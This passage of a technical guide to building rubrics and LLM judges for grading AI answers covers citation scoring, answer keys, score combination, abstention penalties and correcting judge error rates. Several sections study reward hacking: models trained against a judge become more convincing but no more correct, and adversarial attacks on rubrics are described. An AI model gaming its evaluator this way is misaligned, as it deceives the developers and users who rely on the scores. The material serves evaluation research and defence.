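| GPT-5, without search | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Qwen_DR, a research agent | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Farui, a legal product | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.38 |

Qwen_DR cited the most and had the highest Support but the lowest Trust. Farui had the highest Trust because its few citations were mostly correct, but its reports left out most of what the tasks required.

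Half of the Support score depends on how many authorities the report cites. A subtopic gets the top mark for three or more, as long as they include both a law and a case, even if the report misdescribes them. On its own, this count would reward citations just for being present. Multiplying Support by Trust corrects for this, because a bad citation that raises Support also lowers Trust.

The formula has a gap at the other end. A report with no citations gets a Trust of 1. If GPT-5 had removed every citation without losing any Coverage, its Support would have fallen to 0 and its final score would have been about 0.95 instead of 0.98. Removing the citations raises the final score whenever

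$$\text{Trust} < \frac{\text{Coverage}}{\text{Coverage} + \text{Support}}$$

With GPT-5's averages, the threshold is 0.83, just below its Trust of 0.86, so some of its reports would probably have scored higher without citations. Anyone who uses the formula for a task that requires sources should give an uncited report a Trust of 0.

Trust is also an average, so padding can raise it, just as truisms raise a faithfulness score. A report with one invented authority would score 0.9 if it also cited a basic statute accurately nine times, even if its main conclusion rested on that authority.

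Using all three checks helps correct reports more than using the existence check alone. Li and colleagues had a language model revise reports written by a Qwen model that could search laws and cases. Given only the existence results, the revision raised Trust from 0.74 to 0.81, but average fidelity and applicability fell slightly. Given the results of all three checks, it raised Trust to 0.89, and both fidelity and applicability improved. Some of this gain may come from satisfying the particular judge, because the revisions followed the same kind of check that later produced the score.

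Giving a system better search tools didn't have the same effect. When the Qwen model gained access to a case database in addition to law search, Support rose from 0.34 to 0.49, but Trust fell from 0.80 to 0.74. Across all 72 reports, the model cited four cases when it had no search tools and 146 when it had the case database, which gave it more chances to misread a judgment.

The judge's verdicts look fairly reliable by the benchmark's own standards. A legal expert reviewed 837 of them and chose the same label about 90% of the time. That expert had led the work on the scoring rules, so the agreement shows that the judge follows the rules but doesn't show whether other lawyers would agree with them.

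### When a supporting source wasn't the basis for the claim

A reference can pass all three checks even if the system didn't use it to write the claim. A model may write from its training that ice is less dense than water, then search for a page that confirms it. The page exists, contains the densities and supports the claim, but the model would have written the same sentence without it.

For many purposes, it doesn't matter whether the model took its answer from the cited page. A reader can confirm the density of ice from the page either way, and a score for citation support should give full credit. It matters when someone needs the system to rely on its documents. A company may update a safety manual and expect the answers to change, but a model that answers from memory will keep giving the old advice and citing the manual for it.

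Looking for support after writing also makes it easier to defend a mistake. A model that has written that ice floats because of surface tension can search until it finds a web page with the same claim, and its citation can then pass all three checks.

A designer can test whether a system used the source it cites by changing that source. For answer C, the designer could change the density of ice on the textbook page from 0.92 to 0.85 and have the system answer the question again with only the altered page. If the answer gives 0.85, the system took the figure from the page. If it gives 0.92 and still cites the page, the figure came from somewhere else, most likely from memory, and the citation now fails on fidelity. The test works best with altered figures that the model is unlikely to flag as wrong, because a model that flags the error has also used the page.

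## Choosing criteria and combining them into one score

The best main criterion for factual claims depends on what the judge can compare an answer with. The table covers four common situations, and if more than one applies, a designer should usually choose the highest row that suits the task. For example, a contract summary belongs in the second row even if a model summary exists, because many different summaries would be acceptable.

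| What the evaluator has | Main criterion | What it leaves unmeasured | Secondary criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer key | The answer's conclusion matches the key | Correct answers missing from the key; false claims elsewhere in the answer | A fact check for answers that don't match; a penalty for false claims |
| A closed set of documents | Faithfulness to the documents | Errors in the documents; what the answer leaves out | Coverage of required facts; declining where the documents are silent |
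| Open search | Factual correctness of each claim | Claims that a search can't settle; what the answer leaves out | Coverage of required facts; citation checks if the task asks for sources |
| Nothing but the answer | A match with an answer the judge worked out alone | Anything the judge can't work out | Human review of a sample; clarity, reported separately |

### With an answer key

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, measured how much of a rubric's value comes from the official answer it contains. Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, graded the same answers to twelve questions from Taiwanese national exams. Lin measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation in scores due to differences between answers rather than between judges. The correlation was 0.880 with the full rubric,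 0.888 with the official answer alone, and 0.628 with neither.

Removing the detailed criteria made no measurable difference as long as the judges kept the answer key. Removing the key as well raised the average score by 7.4% of full marks. Without the key, the judges could still separate strong answers from weak ones on a maths question they could solve themselves. On questions they could check only against the key, the spread in scores between answers shrank to about a third of its former size.

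These figures measure agreement among models, and no human examiner marked the answers, so the judges could have agreed on the wrong marks. Three of the twelve questions were essays with no official answer, and nobody wrote the answers to exploit the rubric. The result is a good reason to write the answer key before developing elaborate criteria, but it doesn't show that the criteria are useless.

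Answer keys also omit some correct answers. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, had people check the facts in 400 answers to trivia and search-engine questions. They estimate that about 30% of the answers that didn't match the dataset's key were factually correct, while only about 4% of those that matched were incorrect. A match with the key is strong evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong.

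Their grader, FactForm, accepts an answer that matches the key and looks up the facts only when the answer doesn't match. It searches using the question alone, so a persuasive wrong answer can't affect which evidence it finds. Compared with a judge that had only the key, FactForm took fewer marks from correct answers (an average loss of 0.082 instead of 0.198) but gave more to wrong ones (0.073 instead of 0.027). A designer who mainly wants to keep wrong answers from passing may therefore prefer a judge with only the key, although it will reject some good answers.

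An answer key is only useful if the judge follows it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct keys with false ones and measured whether judges still graded by the key they were given. On science questions with a plausible but false key, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 77.1%. With an unrelated answer as the key, it fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. GPT-5's accuracy fell by less than three percentage points in either case.

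Lee and colleagues kept only false answer keys that contradicted what the judge had learned in training, so these figures overstate the problem for ordinary keys. The judge may still reject a correct answer when a fact has changed since its training or when a company's own rule differs from common practice.

### A key for the conclusion and a rubric for the steps

Designers often add a rubric because a pass-or-fail check against an answer key gives little information. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) used both. AI agents received raw data on gene activity at different positions in a tissue and had to reach a specified scientific conclusion. A program compared each conclusion with the key, while four LLM judges scored the record of the agent's work against a rubric of important analysis steps.

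Of 792 runs, 47 (5.9%) reached the right conclusion. Of the 770 runs that all four judges scored, 725 (94.2%) had a rubric score above zero. Runs that reached the right conclusion averaged 72.2% on the rubric, and the others averaged 45.8%.

An agent can do several steps properly before going wrong, so a failed run can earn nearly half marks without a grading mistake. But the 45.8% figure doesn't measure how often the conclusions were right. Even among runs in the top tenth of rubric scores, only 34.2% passed.

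The two scores can also rank models differently. With the same software, Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 8 runs and GPT-5.4 passed 4, out of 72 runs each, but GPT-5.4 averaged about 63% on the rubric and Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 46.5%. The pass counts are too small to establish which model is better, but someone with only the rubric scores would have seen a clear win for GPT-5.4.

The answer key has a weakness too, since it rejects valid conclusions that the benchmark's creators hadn't anticipated. Diks and colleagues use the rubric to find such cases and diagnose failures, but they leave it out of the benchmark score. This approach is sensible for any task with a checkable conclusion.

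### With documents or open search

When an answer has to come from a set of documents, giving the judge those documents matters more than buying a better judge. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had three judges assess 1,100 claims in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad claims a judge flags and the share of good claims it accepts, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but without the documents it did only slightly better than guessing.

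The judge may not need every page. In another test by Kumar and colleagues, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source kept 98% of the success at finding errors that it had with the full source. Giving it the wrong document of the same length raised the number of false complaints per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9. A designer who shortens the source should therefore check that the selection still contains the relevant passages.

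Adding a model answer to the documents can help or hurt. For questions with a single right answer, a judge with the answer key scored 0.919, compared with 0.852 for a judge with the source passage and 0.645 for one with neither. For news summaries, adding a correct reference summary to the article lowered the judge's score from 0.769 to 0.618. It wrongly flagged 70% of the good sentences, up from 31%, probably because it treated anything missing from the reference as an error. The summary result comes from one judge and one dataset, and Kumar and colleagues all work for the same company, Hosho. But the explanation is convincing, since two faithful summaries of an article can include different facts.

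A faithfulness criterion doesn't penalise omissions, which are often the larger problem. In *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, Claude Opus 4.8 contradicted 2.6% of the required points but left out 38.6%. A designer should therefore add a list of required facts. Where many different examples would be valid, the designer can require "at least two of the following" so that answers don't lose marks for choosing different ones.

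Open search needs the same list, plus limits on the search. Aich and colleagues advise that a criterion specify what to check, how much to check, and how to resolve conflicting evidence. For the ice question, the designer might have the judge search for evidence on each claim about density or molecular spacing, prefer textbooks to forum posts, and mark a claim as unresolved if good sources disagree. Searching from the question first, as FactForm does, reduces the chance that answer B's wording will lead the judge to a page about surface tension.

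### With nothing but the answer

A judge without an answer key or source can only assess whether an answer looks right, and training can exploit this. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer school maths problems and judge its own answers. Training then made the model more likely to write answers like those it had accepted. Zhou hid the correct answers from the judge and used them only to measure the results.

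| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that the judge passed | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Answers that were correct | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Wrong answers that the judge passed | 65.1% | 90.6% |

The last row comes from one of three training runs, and the other "after" figures average all three. The model became much better at convincing the judge without improving at maths. A panel of judges from three model families, which passed an answer only if all three accepted it, still passed 55% of the wrong answers.

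Zhou's remedy is to withhold the answer while the judge forms its own:

1. The judge sees only the question and solves it.
2. It commits to a final answer.
3. It passes the other model's answer only if the two match exactly.

With this method, the same judge passed about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones. On a smaller set of 128 questions, Zhou also tried leaving the other model's answer in view but making the judge write its own answer first. The judge then passed 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when the prompt only told it to recompute the result. The improvement therefore seems to come from making the judge commit to an answer first, though withholding the other answer is the surest way to keep it from influencing the judge.

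The remedy works because a wrong answer can pass only if the judge independently makes the same mistake. The judge solved 93% of the problems, so its false-positive rate should be at most about 7%. The actual rate was lower because two wrong answers to a maths problem are often different numbers. When only two answers are possible, however, wrong answers always match. For example, a judge that wrongly answers that ice is denser than water will pass every response that makes the same mistake.

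Zhou's experiment gave the judge a large advantage because the answering model had to reply without written reasoning, which kept its accuracy near 20%. When allowed to reason, the model got 84% right before training and had far less opportunity to fool the judge. Committing to an answer first doesn't help a judge that can't solve the problems. On programming tasks, committing first reduced how much larger judges overrated selected answers but slightly increased overrating by the smallest judge.

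Obscure facts are another difficulty. Kumar and colleagues found that a judge given a question and answer but no source rejected 54% of correct answers, compared with 20% when it saw the answer alone. They suspect that the question led the judge to produce its own answer and mark down anything different. The two prompts also differed in wording, so this explanation isn't certain, but a judge's guess is clearly a poor answer key for obscure facts.

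Exact matching won't work for open-ended answers, such as an explanation of why ice floats. A designer could have the judge list the required facts before it reads the answer, then check the answer against the list. Zhou leaves open-ended answers to future work and so doesn't test this version. It would be safer for a person to correct the list before the judge uses it, making it an ordinary answer key. If nobody can supply a key and the judge can't answer the question reliably, the designer can still score clarity but shouldn't call the result accuracy.

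### Combining the scores for the ice answers

Good criteria can still give a misleading total. The table shows the scores for the three ice answers combined in several ways. The presence score comes from the original rubric, and the faithfulness score comes from checking each claim against the textbook passage. The two required facts are that ice floats because it is less dense than water, and that hydrogen bonds hold its molecules farther apart than in liquid water.

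| Score | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Faithfulness | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Correct coverage of the two facts | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 60% presence, 40% faithfulness | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Presence × faithfulness | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Coverage × faithfulness | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |

With 60% of the weight on presence and 40% on faithfulness, answer B gets 0.6 × 1.00 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.70 and answer A gets 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 1.00 = 0.64. The wrong answer still scores higher than the plain correct one, despite the large weight on faithfulness. Answer A scores higher only when presence has less than about 56% of the weight, and even with equal weights the gap is small, at 0.70 to 0.625.

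Multiplying presence by faithfulness puts A ahead, at 0.40 against 0.25, because B's vocabulary no longer makes up for its false claims. But A still loses more than half its marks for omitting terms and a reference that the question didn't require. The product is also easy to game. Adding eight truisms about ice to B raises its faithfulness from 1 in 4 to 9 in 12, and its product to 0.75.

Scoring correct coverage instead of presence solves both problems. Answer B scores zero, with or without the truisms. Answer A gets half marks because it gives the reason but not the mechanism behind it. If the designer considers the comparison of densities a complete answer to the question, the list should omit the mechanism, and A should get full marks.

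An answer can state both required facts and still hide one dangerous falsehood among truisms, so a designer who worries about this should check for serious errors separately.

The choice of criteria may matter more than their weights. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed and compared several weighting schemes, including some that grouped criteria into a hierarchy. None gave a consistent improvement. All of them averaged the scores, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from multiplying. It fits the ice example, where moving from a 60–40 mix to equal weights barely puts A ahead of B, while changing the criterion lowers B's score to zero.

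### What gates and products cost

A gate is a criterion that sets the whole score to zero if the answer fails it. Maloo makes every mandatory criterion a gate and argues that a financial model with the wrong discount rate has negative value however well it is presented. An answer that passes them all starts at 0.40 and can earn up to 0.60 more for other qualities. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) uses gates for a similar reason. One task is to write instructions for a machine tool, and instructions that would make the tool collide with something score zero even if the finished shape is almost perfect.

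If the judge wrongly fails a correct answer at a gate, that answer scores zero. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared an LLM judge with human ratings of answers to legal questions. The judge passed only about 3% of the answers that people considered wrong, but it failed 15% of those they considered correct, sometimes because a true answer lacked detail. If a rubric had three gates that each wrongly failed 15% of correct answers, and the mistakes were independent, about 39% of fully correct answers would score zero.

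Products have the same problem in a milder form. If the judge wrongly rejects one of answer A's three claims, A's score falls from 0.50 to 0.33. If the judge misses the one required fact that A states, A's score falls to zero and ties with B's. Products are also harder to interpret than averages. An answer that scores 0.8 on each of three measures gets 0.51, which sounds much worse than 0.8.

A correct verdict can still discard useful information. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark for web-search agents, gives a group of items zero if the agent fails any critical item in it, and otherwise averages the rest. *PPT-Eval* (2026) criticises this rule with the example of an agent that added the right shape to a slide but put it in the wrong place. The rule would give that agent the same score as one that did nothing.

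A designer can soften a gate by reducing the score instead of setting it to zero. FactForm multiplies its main score by 0.25 when it finds a serious factual error. In the 60–40 mix, that penalty would lower B from 0.70 to about 0.18, well below A, but only if the judge catches B's error. If the judge penalized A by mistake, A would lose much of its score but keep 0.16.

It is best to gate only the main conclusion and give partial credit for details. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, does this in several task types. It also uses the same verdicts to report both the weighted share of requirements met and the share of responses that meet every requirement. The first is better for comparing systems, while the second is more useful to someone who wants to use the output without correcting it.

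### How to treat "I don't know"

Coverage multiplied by faithfulness would give zero to both answer B and an honest "I don't know". B deserves less, because a reader may believe it. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* separates the two by giving 1 point for a required fact, half a point for a partial one, nothing for an omission, and −2 for a contradiction. With $M$, $P$, $S$ and $C$ as the number of each, the score is

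$$s = \frac{M + 0.5P - 2C}{M + P + S + 2C}$$

For the two required facts about ice, answer C scores 1, answer A scores 0.5, "I don't know" scores 0 and answer B scores −1. But if a lenient judge gave B a partial verdict on both facts because it addresses the right topics, B would score 0.5 and tie with A. A designer who borrows the formula should therefore reserve partial credit for true but incomplete statements.

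The size of the penalty determines when guessing pays. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $k$ points. A system that has probability $p$ of being right gains from answering when

$$p - k(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{k}{k+1}$$

If wrong answers carry no penalty, any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) found that none of the four common benchmarks it examined gave any credit for declining to answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests systems that answer from a company's documents, uses a penalty of $k = 4$, so answering raises the expected score only above 80% confidence. The rubric in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) takes off half a point for an error on some medical criteria and nothing for an omission.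 By the same arithmetic, a guess would raise the expected score at just over 33% confidence, which seems low for advice about cancer.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) also tests a version without penalties. For a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer earns 0 and declining earns 0.75. This gives the same incentive as a penalty of 3 points, but a system that never answers averages 0.75, which looks like a good mark. The penalty version gives that system zero, so its scores are easier to interpret. With either version, the designer should also report how often each system declined.

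These rules assume that the system could have answered. If the documents don't contain the answer, saying so is the correct response and should get full marks. So before scoring starts, the designer has to record which questions the documents cover.

The judge's instructions also need to say that caution isn't an error. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) instructs its judge not to mark down a correct answer for being brief or hedged, and to give high marks for truthfulness to an answer that expresses appropriate uncertainty. This suits a measure of truthfulness, but it needs to be paired with a separate coverage score, or a system could do well by expressing uncertainty about everything.

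### When terms and citations deserve their own score

The designer should give credit for a technical term when the reader needs that particular term, for example to find the right law or medical code. Otherwise, the credit should go to the explanation, whatever its wording.

Graders can disagree badly if the rubric doesn't say whether an answer must name the relevant legal provision. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes an answer to a Thai bar exam question that reached an acceptable conclusion without naming Section 1023/1, the provision that decided the case. Three human examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8. The examiner who gave 1 did so because the answer left out the section, while the one who gave 7 accepted that the reasoning implied it. Three LLM judges gave 5.5, 5.5 and 6, close to the human average but unlike any of the human marks. A separate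 criterion for naming the section would have shown what the examiners disagreed about.

Citations deserve a score when the task asks for sources or when readers will use them to check the answer. That score should stay apart from accuracy, because a true claim doesn't become false when it lacks a reference. The rubrics used in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* make this possible by putting citation and presentation criteria in their own sections, outside factual accuracy. For the ice answers, a separate report would look like this:

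| Measure | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required facts stated correctly | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Claims that the textbook passage supports | 3 of 3 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| References that support their claim | None given | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Claims with a supporting reference | 0 of 3 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

The ice question didn't require sources, so the last two rows shouldn't affect the grade, and answer A loses no points. If it had, A would still be accurate but would fail the citation requirement, and three of C's claims would count as true but uncited.

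A designer who needs one number can set a minimum for citations and rank the answers that meet it by accuracy. Li and colleagues multiply the two kinds of score in their legal benchmark, which makes sense when a claim without authority is of little use. An invented reference should be treated more strictly than a missing one, because it misleads anyone who tries to check the answer. It should never earn credit, and when people will rely on the sources, one confirmed fabrication is a good reason to reject the whole answer.

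## Checking the scorer before and during use

A rubric and its judge can look sound and still pass many wrong answers, so the designer has to measure their errors before relying on a score and again when the answers change.

### Labelling a sample by hand

People who know the subject should decide whether each answer meets each criterion, without seeing the judge's verdicts. Most of the sample should be randomly selected answers from the system that the judge will grade. These may include few answers like B, so the designer should add some wrong answers with technical terms and convincing references. The designer can use the edited answers from the paired insertion test for this.

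Overall agreement with the labels is a poor summary of the result. In this invented example, the judge agrees with people on 180 of 200 answers for both criteria.

| Criterion | Agreement | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that ice is less dense than liquid water | 90% | 34% (17 of 50) | 2% (3 of 150) |
| Explains that hydrogen bonds hold the molecules farther apart in ice | 90% | 4% (4 of 100) | 16% (16 of 100) |

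The false-negative rate is the share of good answers that the judge rejects. On the first criterion, the judge passes a third of the wrong answers, while on the second it mostly errs by rejecting good ones. Passing wrong answers matters more for training, because a model can learn to produce the ones that pass.

The designer should also report the false-positive rate separately for ordinary wrong answers and for the added ones. If the rate is much higher for the added ones, terms or references are probably helping them pass. Small samples make these comparisons less precise. The 34% above, for example, has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

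### Correcting a pass rate

The error rates can also correct a system's overall pass rate. Suppose a judge passes 95% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, and passes 65% of a system's answers in total. Write $t$ for the share of good answers that it passes, $f$ for its false-positive rate, $p$ for the observed pass rate and $\theta$ for the true share of good answers. Then

$$p = t\theta + f(1-\theta), \quad \text{so} \quad \theta = \frac{p-f}{t-f} = \frac{0.65-0.20}{0.95-0.20} = 0.60$$

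Of every 100 answers, 60 are good and 57 of those pass. The other 40 are bad and 8 of those pass, so 65 pass in total. Correcting the 65% pass rate for these errors gives the true rate of 60%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common something is from an imperfect test.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) shows that an uncorrected pass rate overstates the quality of weak systems and understates that of strong ones. For the judge in this example, wrongly passed and wrongly failed answers cancel out when 80% of answers are good. A system with 90% good answers would get a pass rate of 87.5%.

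The corrected rate is less certain than it looks, because the designer has to estimate $t$ and $f$ from a limited number of labels. If the judge grades $n$ answers, and people have labelled $m_1$ good and $m_0$ bad answers, the standard error is approximately

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{t-f}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2 f(1-f)}{m_0} + \frac{\theta^2\, t(1-t)}{m_1}}$$

With 1,000 graded answers and 100 labels of each type, the 95% interval around the corrected 60% runs from about 53% to 67%. Grading an unlimited number of answers would narrow it only to about 55% to 65%, so beyond a certain point only more labels help. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about ten answers of each type, then using the judge's early error rates to decide which type needs more labels.

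When the judge can barely tell good answers from bad, $t-f$ is small, and dividing by it magnifies every error. If the judge passes bad answers as often as good ones, $t-f$ is zero and the formula has no solution.

The judge in *Catching One in Five* (2026) detected only about a fifth of the failure patterns people had identified, so a reported failure rate near zero gives almost no information about the true rate.

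The correction should exclude the added answers like B, because it depends on the false-positive rate for the wrong answers the system actually writes. If including them raised the measured rate from 20% to 35%, the corrected figure would fall from 60% to 50% even though the system's answers had not changed.

The correction also applies only to averages. It shows that about 8 of the 65 passing answers are bad, but not which ones, so it can't fix an individual grade or training reward. For a weighted sum, the designer can correct each criterion's pass rate and then combine them. This doesn't work for gates or products, because their results depend on which errors occur together.

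### Why the correction expires

Suppose a developer tunes the system to score higher with this judge. The share of good answers stays at 60%, but the bad ones now resemble answer B, and the judge passes 50% of them instead of 20%.

| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| True share of good answers | 60% | 60% |
| Bad answers that the judge passes | 20% | 50% |
| Observed pass rate | 65% | 77% |
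| Rate after the original correction | 60% | 76% |
| Rate after a correction with new labels | 60% | 60% |

The original correction turns 77% into 76%, so it makes a system that hasn't improved look 16 points better.

A real training run came close to these invented numbers. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school maths problems, using judges that saw each solution but no answer key. In the runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter judge, the false-positive rate rose from 22% to 54%. On separate test problems, the judge's pass rate rose from 66% to 78%, while accuracy was 61% before and after. With a smaller model and a 3-billion-parameter judge, the false-positive rate rose from 27% to 86%.

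Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of good answers changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Training against the judge changes those rates. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points out that this can happen even when the questions are identical, because the system has changed how it writes.

Comparing two systems with one set of judge error rates is risky because those rates can differ between systems. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large judged biology answers from two models. Its pass rate was 38 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones when Qwen 2.5 7B wrote them, but only 9 points higher when Gemma 3 12B did. On the biology questions, one comparison that reused the same error rates gave a confident result in favour of the wrong model. Reuse isn't always harmful, since a different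 judge separated right from wrong maths answers about equally well for both models. But a designer needs labelled answers from each system to know whether it is.

A small sample is enough to expose an error as large as the one in the table. If people label 100 random answers from the tuned system and find 60 good ones, chance is unlikely to explain the difference from 76%. The designer should then re-estimate the error rates or stop reporting a corrected figure.

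### Having someone attack the rubric

A labelled sample contains only the mistakes that systems have already made. To find others, the designer can give the rubric to a person or model and ask for a wrong answer with the highest possible score. An attacker might respond to the rewritten ice rubric with "Ice is less dense than liquid water, but its tightly packed lattice then makes it denser." This answer makes the claim that the first criterion requires, then contradicts it. The designer can fix this by adding that an answer fails if it contradicts the claim elsewhere.

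Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, automate this test for general rubrics that apply to many questions. For each criterion:

1. An attacking model writes 500 responses that aim to score well while violating the criterion's purpose.
2. A judge scores each response from 0 to 10.
3. Another model, which doesn't see the scores, decides whether each response that scored 7 or more is a real exploit.

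The Verified Fool Rate is the share of attacks that both score at least 7 and count as exploits. It was 46.4% for the rubrics that PReMISE derived from human preferences. Roy and colleagues then had a model revise the criteria using examples of answers that had wrongly passed. Its edits included splitting criteria, capping scores and stating what should earn no credit. The fool rate fell to 36.0%, with almost no change in agreement between judges. When they allowed agreement to fall further, the rate dropped to 29.9%.

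More than a third of the attacks still worked after the milder repair. That share is uncertain because people confirmed only 72.7% of the exploits that the checking model reported in a validation sample. The drop in successful attacks is more believable than the share itself if the model made similar mistakes before and after the repair.

Each repair can also make a rubric longer and harder to apply. Roy and colleagues limit a revised criterion to 150 words and two anti-gaming clauses.

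*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to rubrics written for a single question. In one example, a response names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and still gets full marks because the rubric checks only the capital. The paper's system, RubricArmor, looks for a response that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. It accepts a revision to the rubric only if the response then fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria remain intact. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

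Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the better answer a higher score in 77.1% of pairs, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. A version that pursued the same adversarial goal without writing out the attacks reached only 71.7%. Models trained with RubricArmor's rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

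These tests measure whether a rubric prefers better answers, not how often a new attacker can fool it. In the main experiments, one model served as the attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer. If that model wrongly treated ice as denser than water, it would probably miss the error in all four roles. A designer should use a different model for at least the quality check and have a specialist read some of the attacks.

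The specialist should also read the highest-scoring answers from the real system, where exploits tend to collect.

### Comparing two judges during tuning

Hand labels are too slow to follow every stage of training. *Rubric Dropout* uses a stronger judge between human checks. Every 20 training steps, the model answers a set of questions kept out of training. GPT-4o-mini, which also supplies the training reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, both grade the answers. Two measures compare the judges:

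- The gap is the training judge's score minus the stronger judge's score.
- The overclaim rate is the share of criteria that the training judge passes and the stronger judge rejects.

Suppose two judges grade an answer on ten equally weighted criteria. The training judge passes eight, the stronger judge passes five, and both pass the same four. The overclaim rate is 40%, because four criteria were passed only by the training judge. The gap between their scores is just 30 points, because the stronger judge also passed one criterion that the training judge failed. In the experiment, the stronger judge rarely did this, so the two measures were usually close.

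In medicine, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising, to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. In science, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. The change in the gap over time is more informative than its size at any one moment, because a judge that is always lenient by the same amount produces a constant gap.

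The proposed remedy, Rubric Dropout, leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the model can't rely on any one criterion to earn points. All answers to the same question are still scored on the same criteria. The table gives averages for steps 400 to 600.

| Subject | Criteria left out | Stronger judge's score | Overclaim rate | Peak score from the stronger judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
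| Medicine | None | 28.2% | 40.4% | 31.2% |
| Medicine | About half | 30.1% | 37.2% | 31.5% |
| Science | None | 50.4% | 37.3% | 67.5% |
| Science | About half | 57.4% | 29.5% | 69.8% |

Leaving out criteria (dropout) slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, ordinary training peaked at 67.5%, ten points above the later average for training with dropout. A developer who saves copies of the model and stops when the stronger judge's score starts to fall would therefore gain more than one who adds dropout and keeps training. Nearly all of these results come from single training runs, so the smaller differences could be chance.

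A stronger judge can't fix a rubric that rewards wording. One medical training rubric, for a question about an elbow injury in young children, has a criterion requiring the exact phrase "ligament laxity". Another criterion requires two synonyms for the injury to appear at least twice each. Both judges would pass an answer that used these terms but got the age range wrong. The experiment partly avoids this problem because its medical test questions have separate rubrics written by physicians.

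The exploitation rate and the self-internalization gap can supplement these two measures.

### How much depends on the judge

The choice of training judge affects the result even when the rubric stays the same. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small model with five different judges. The trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, compared with 0.257 for the untrained model.

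Averaging two judges did not beat using the better judge alone. A model trained on the average of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0.307, between the scores of models trained with either one alone. Liu and colleagues then excluded answers on which the two judges strongly disagreed, by giving each such answer the average reward for its group so that it had no effect on training. This removed about 5% of answers and raised the score to 0.347. With a different pair of judges, and more weight on whichever judge was more certain, the score reached 0.364.

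These gains may not be reliable. On a smaller set of questions, excluding 5% of answers raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, but excluding 2% lowered it to 0.273. Removing so few answers seems unlikely to do that much harm, so differences between training runs may explain part of both results. On a science test with five runs per method, the best combination scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, which isn't a significant difference.

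A judge's initial accuracy seems to predict how much a model can eventually exploit it. Wang tested 12 combinations of judge and trained model, and measured exploitation by the rise in the judge's false-positive rate, as a share of the largest possible rise. The better the judge separated right answers from wrong ones before training, the smaller this rise tended to be (correlation −0.69).

Wang also tested whether exploitation depends on how much more capable the judge is than the model. In one planned comparison, the pair with the larger capability gap reached the halfway point of that rise 3.5 times sooner, the opposite of what this theory predicts. But with only 12 combinations, the data can't fully separate the effect of the judge's ability from the effect of the gap.

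Size alone is a poor guide when choosing a judge. Three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from different developers, ended between 0.37 and 0.85 on the same measure of damage. Even the best of them accepted a solution that was correct until the last step, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31 instead of 41.

### What agreement among judges cannot show

A panel of judges gives much less evidence than its size suggests if its members make the same mistakes. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$ between their errors, the panel is worth about this many independent judges:

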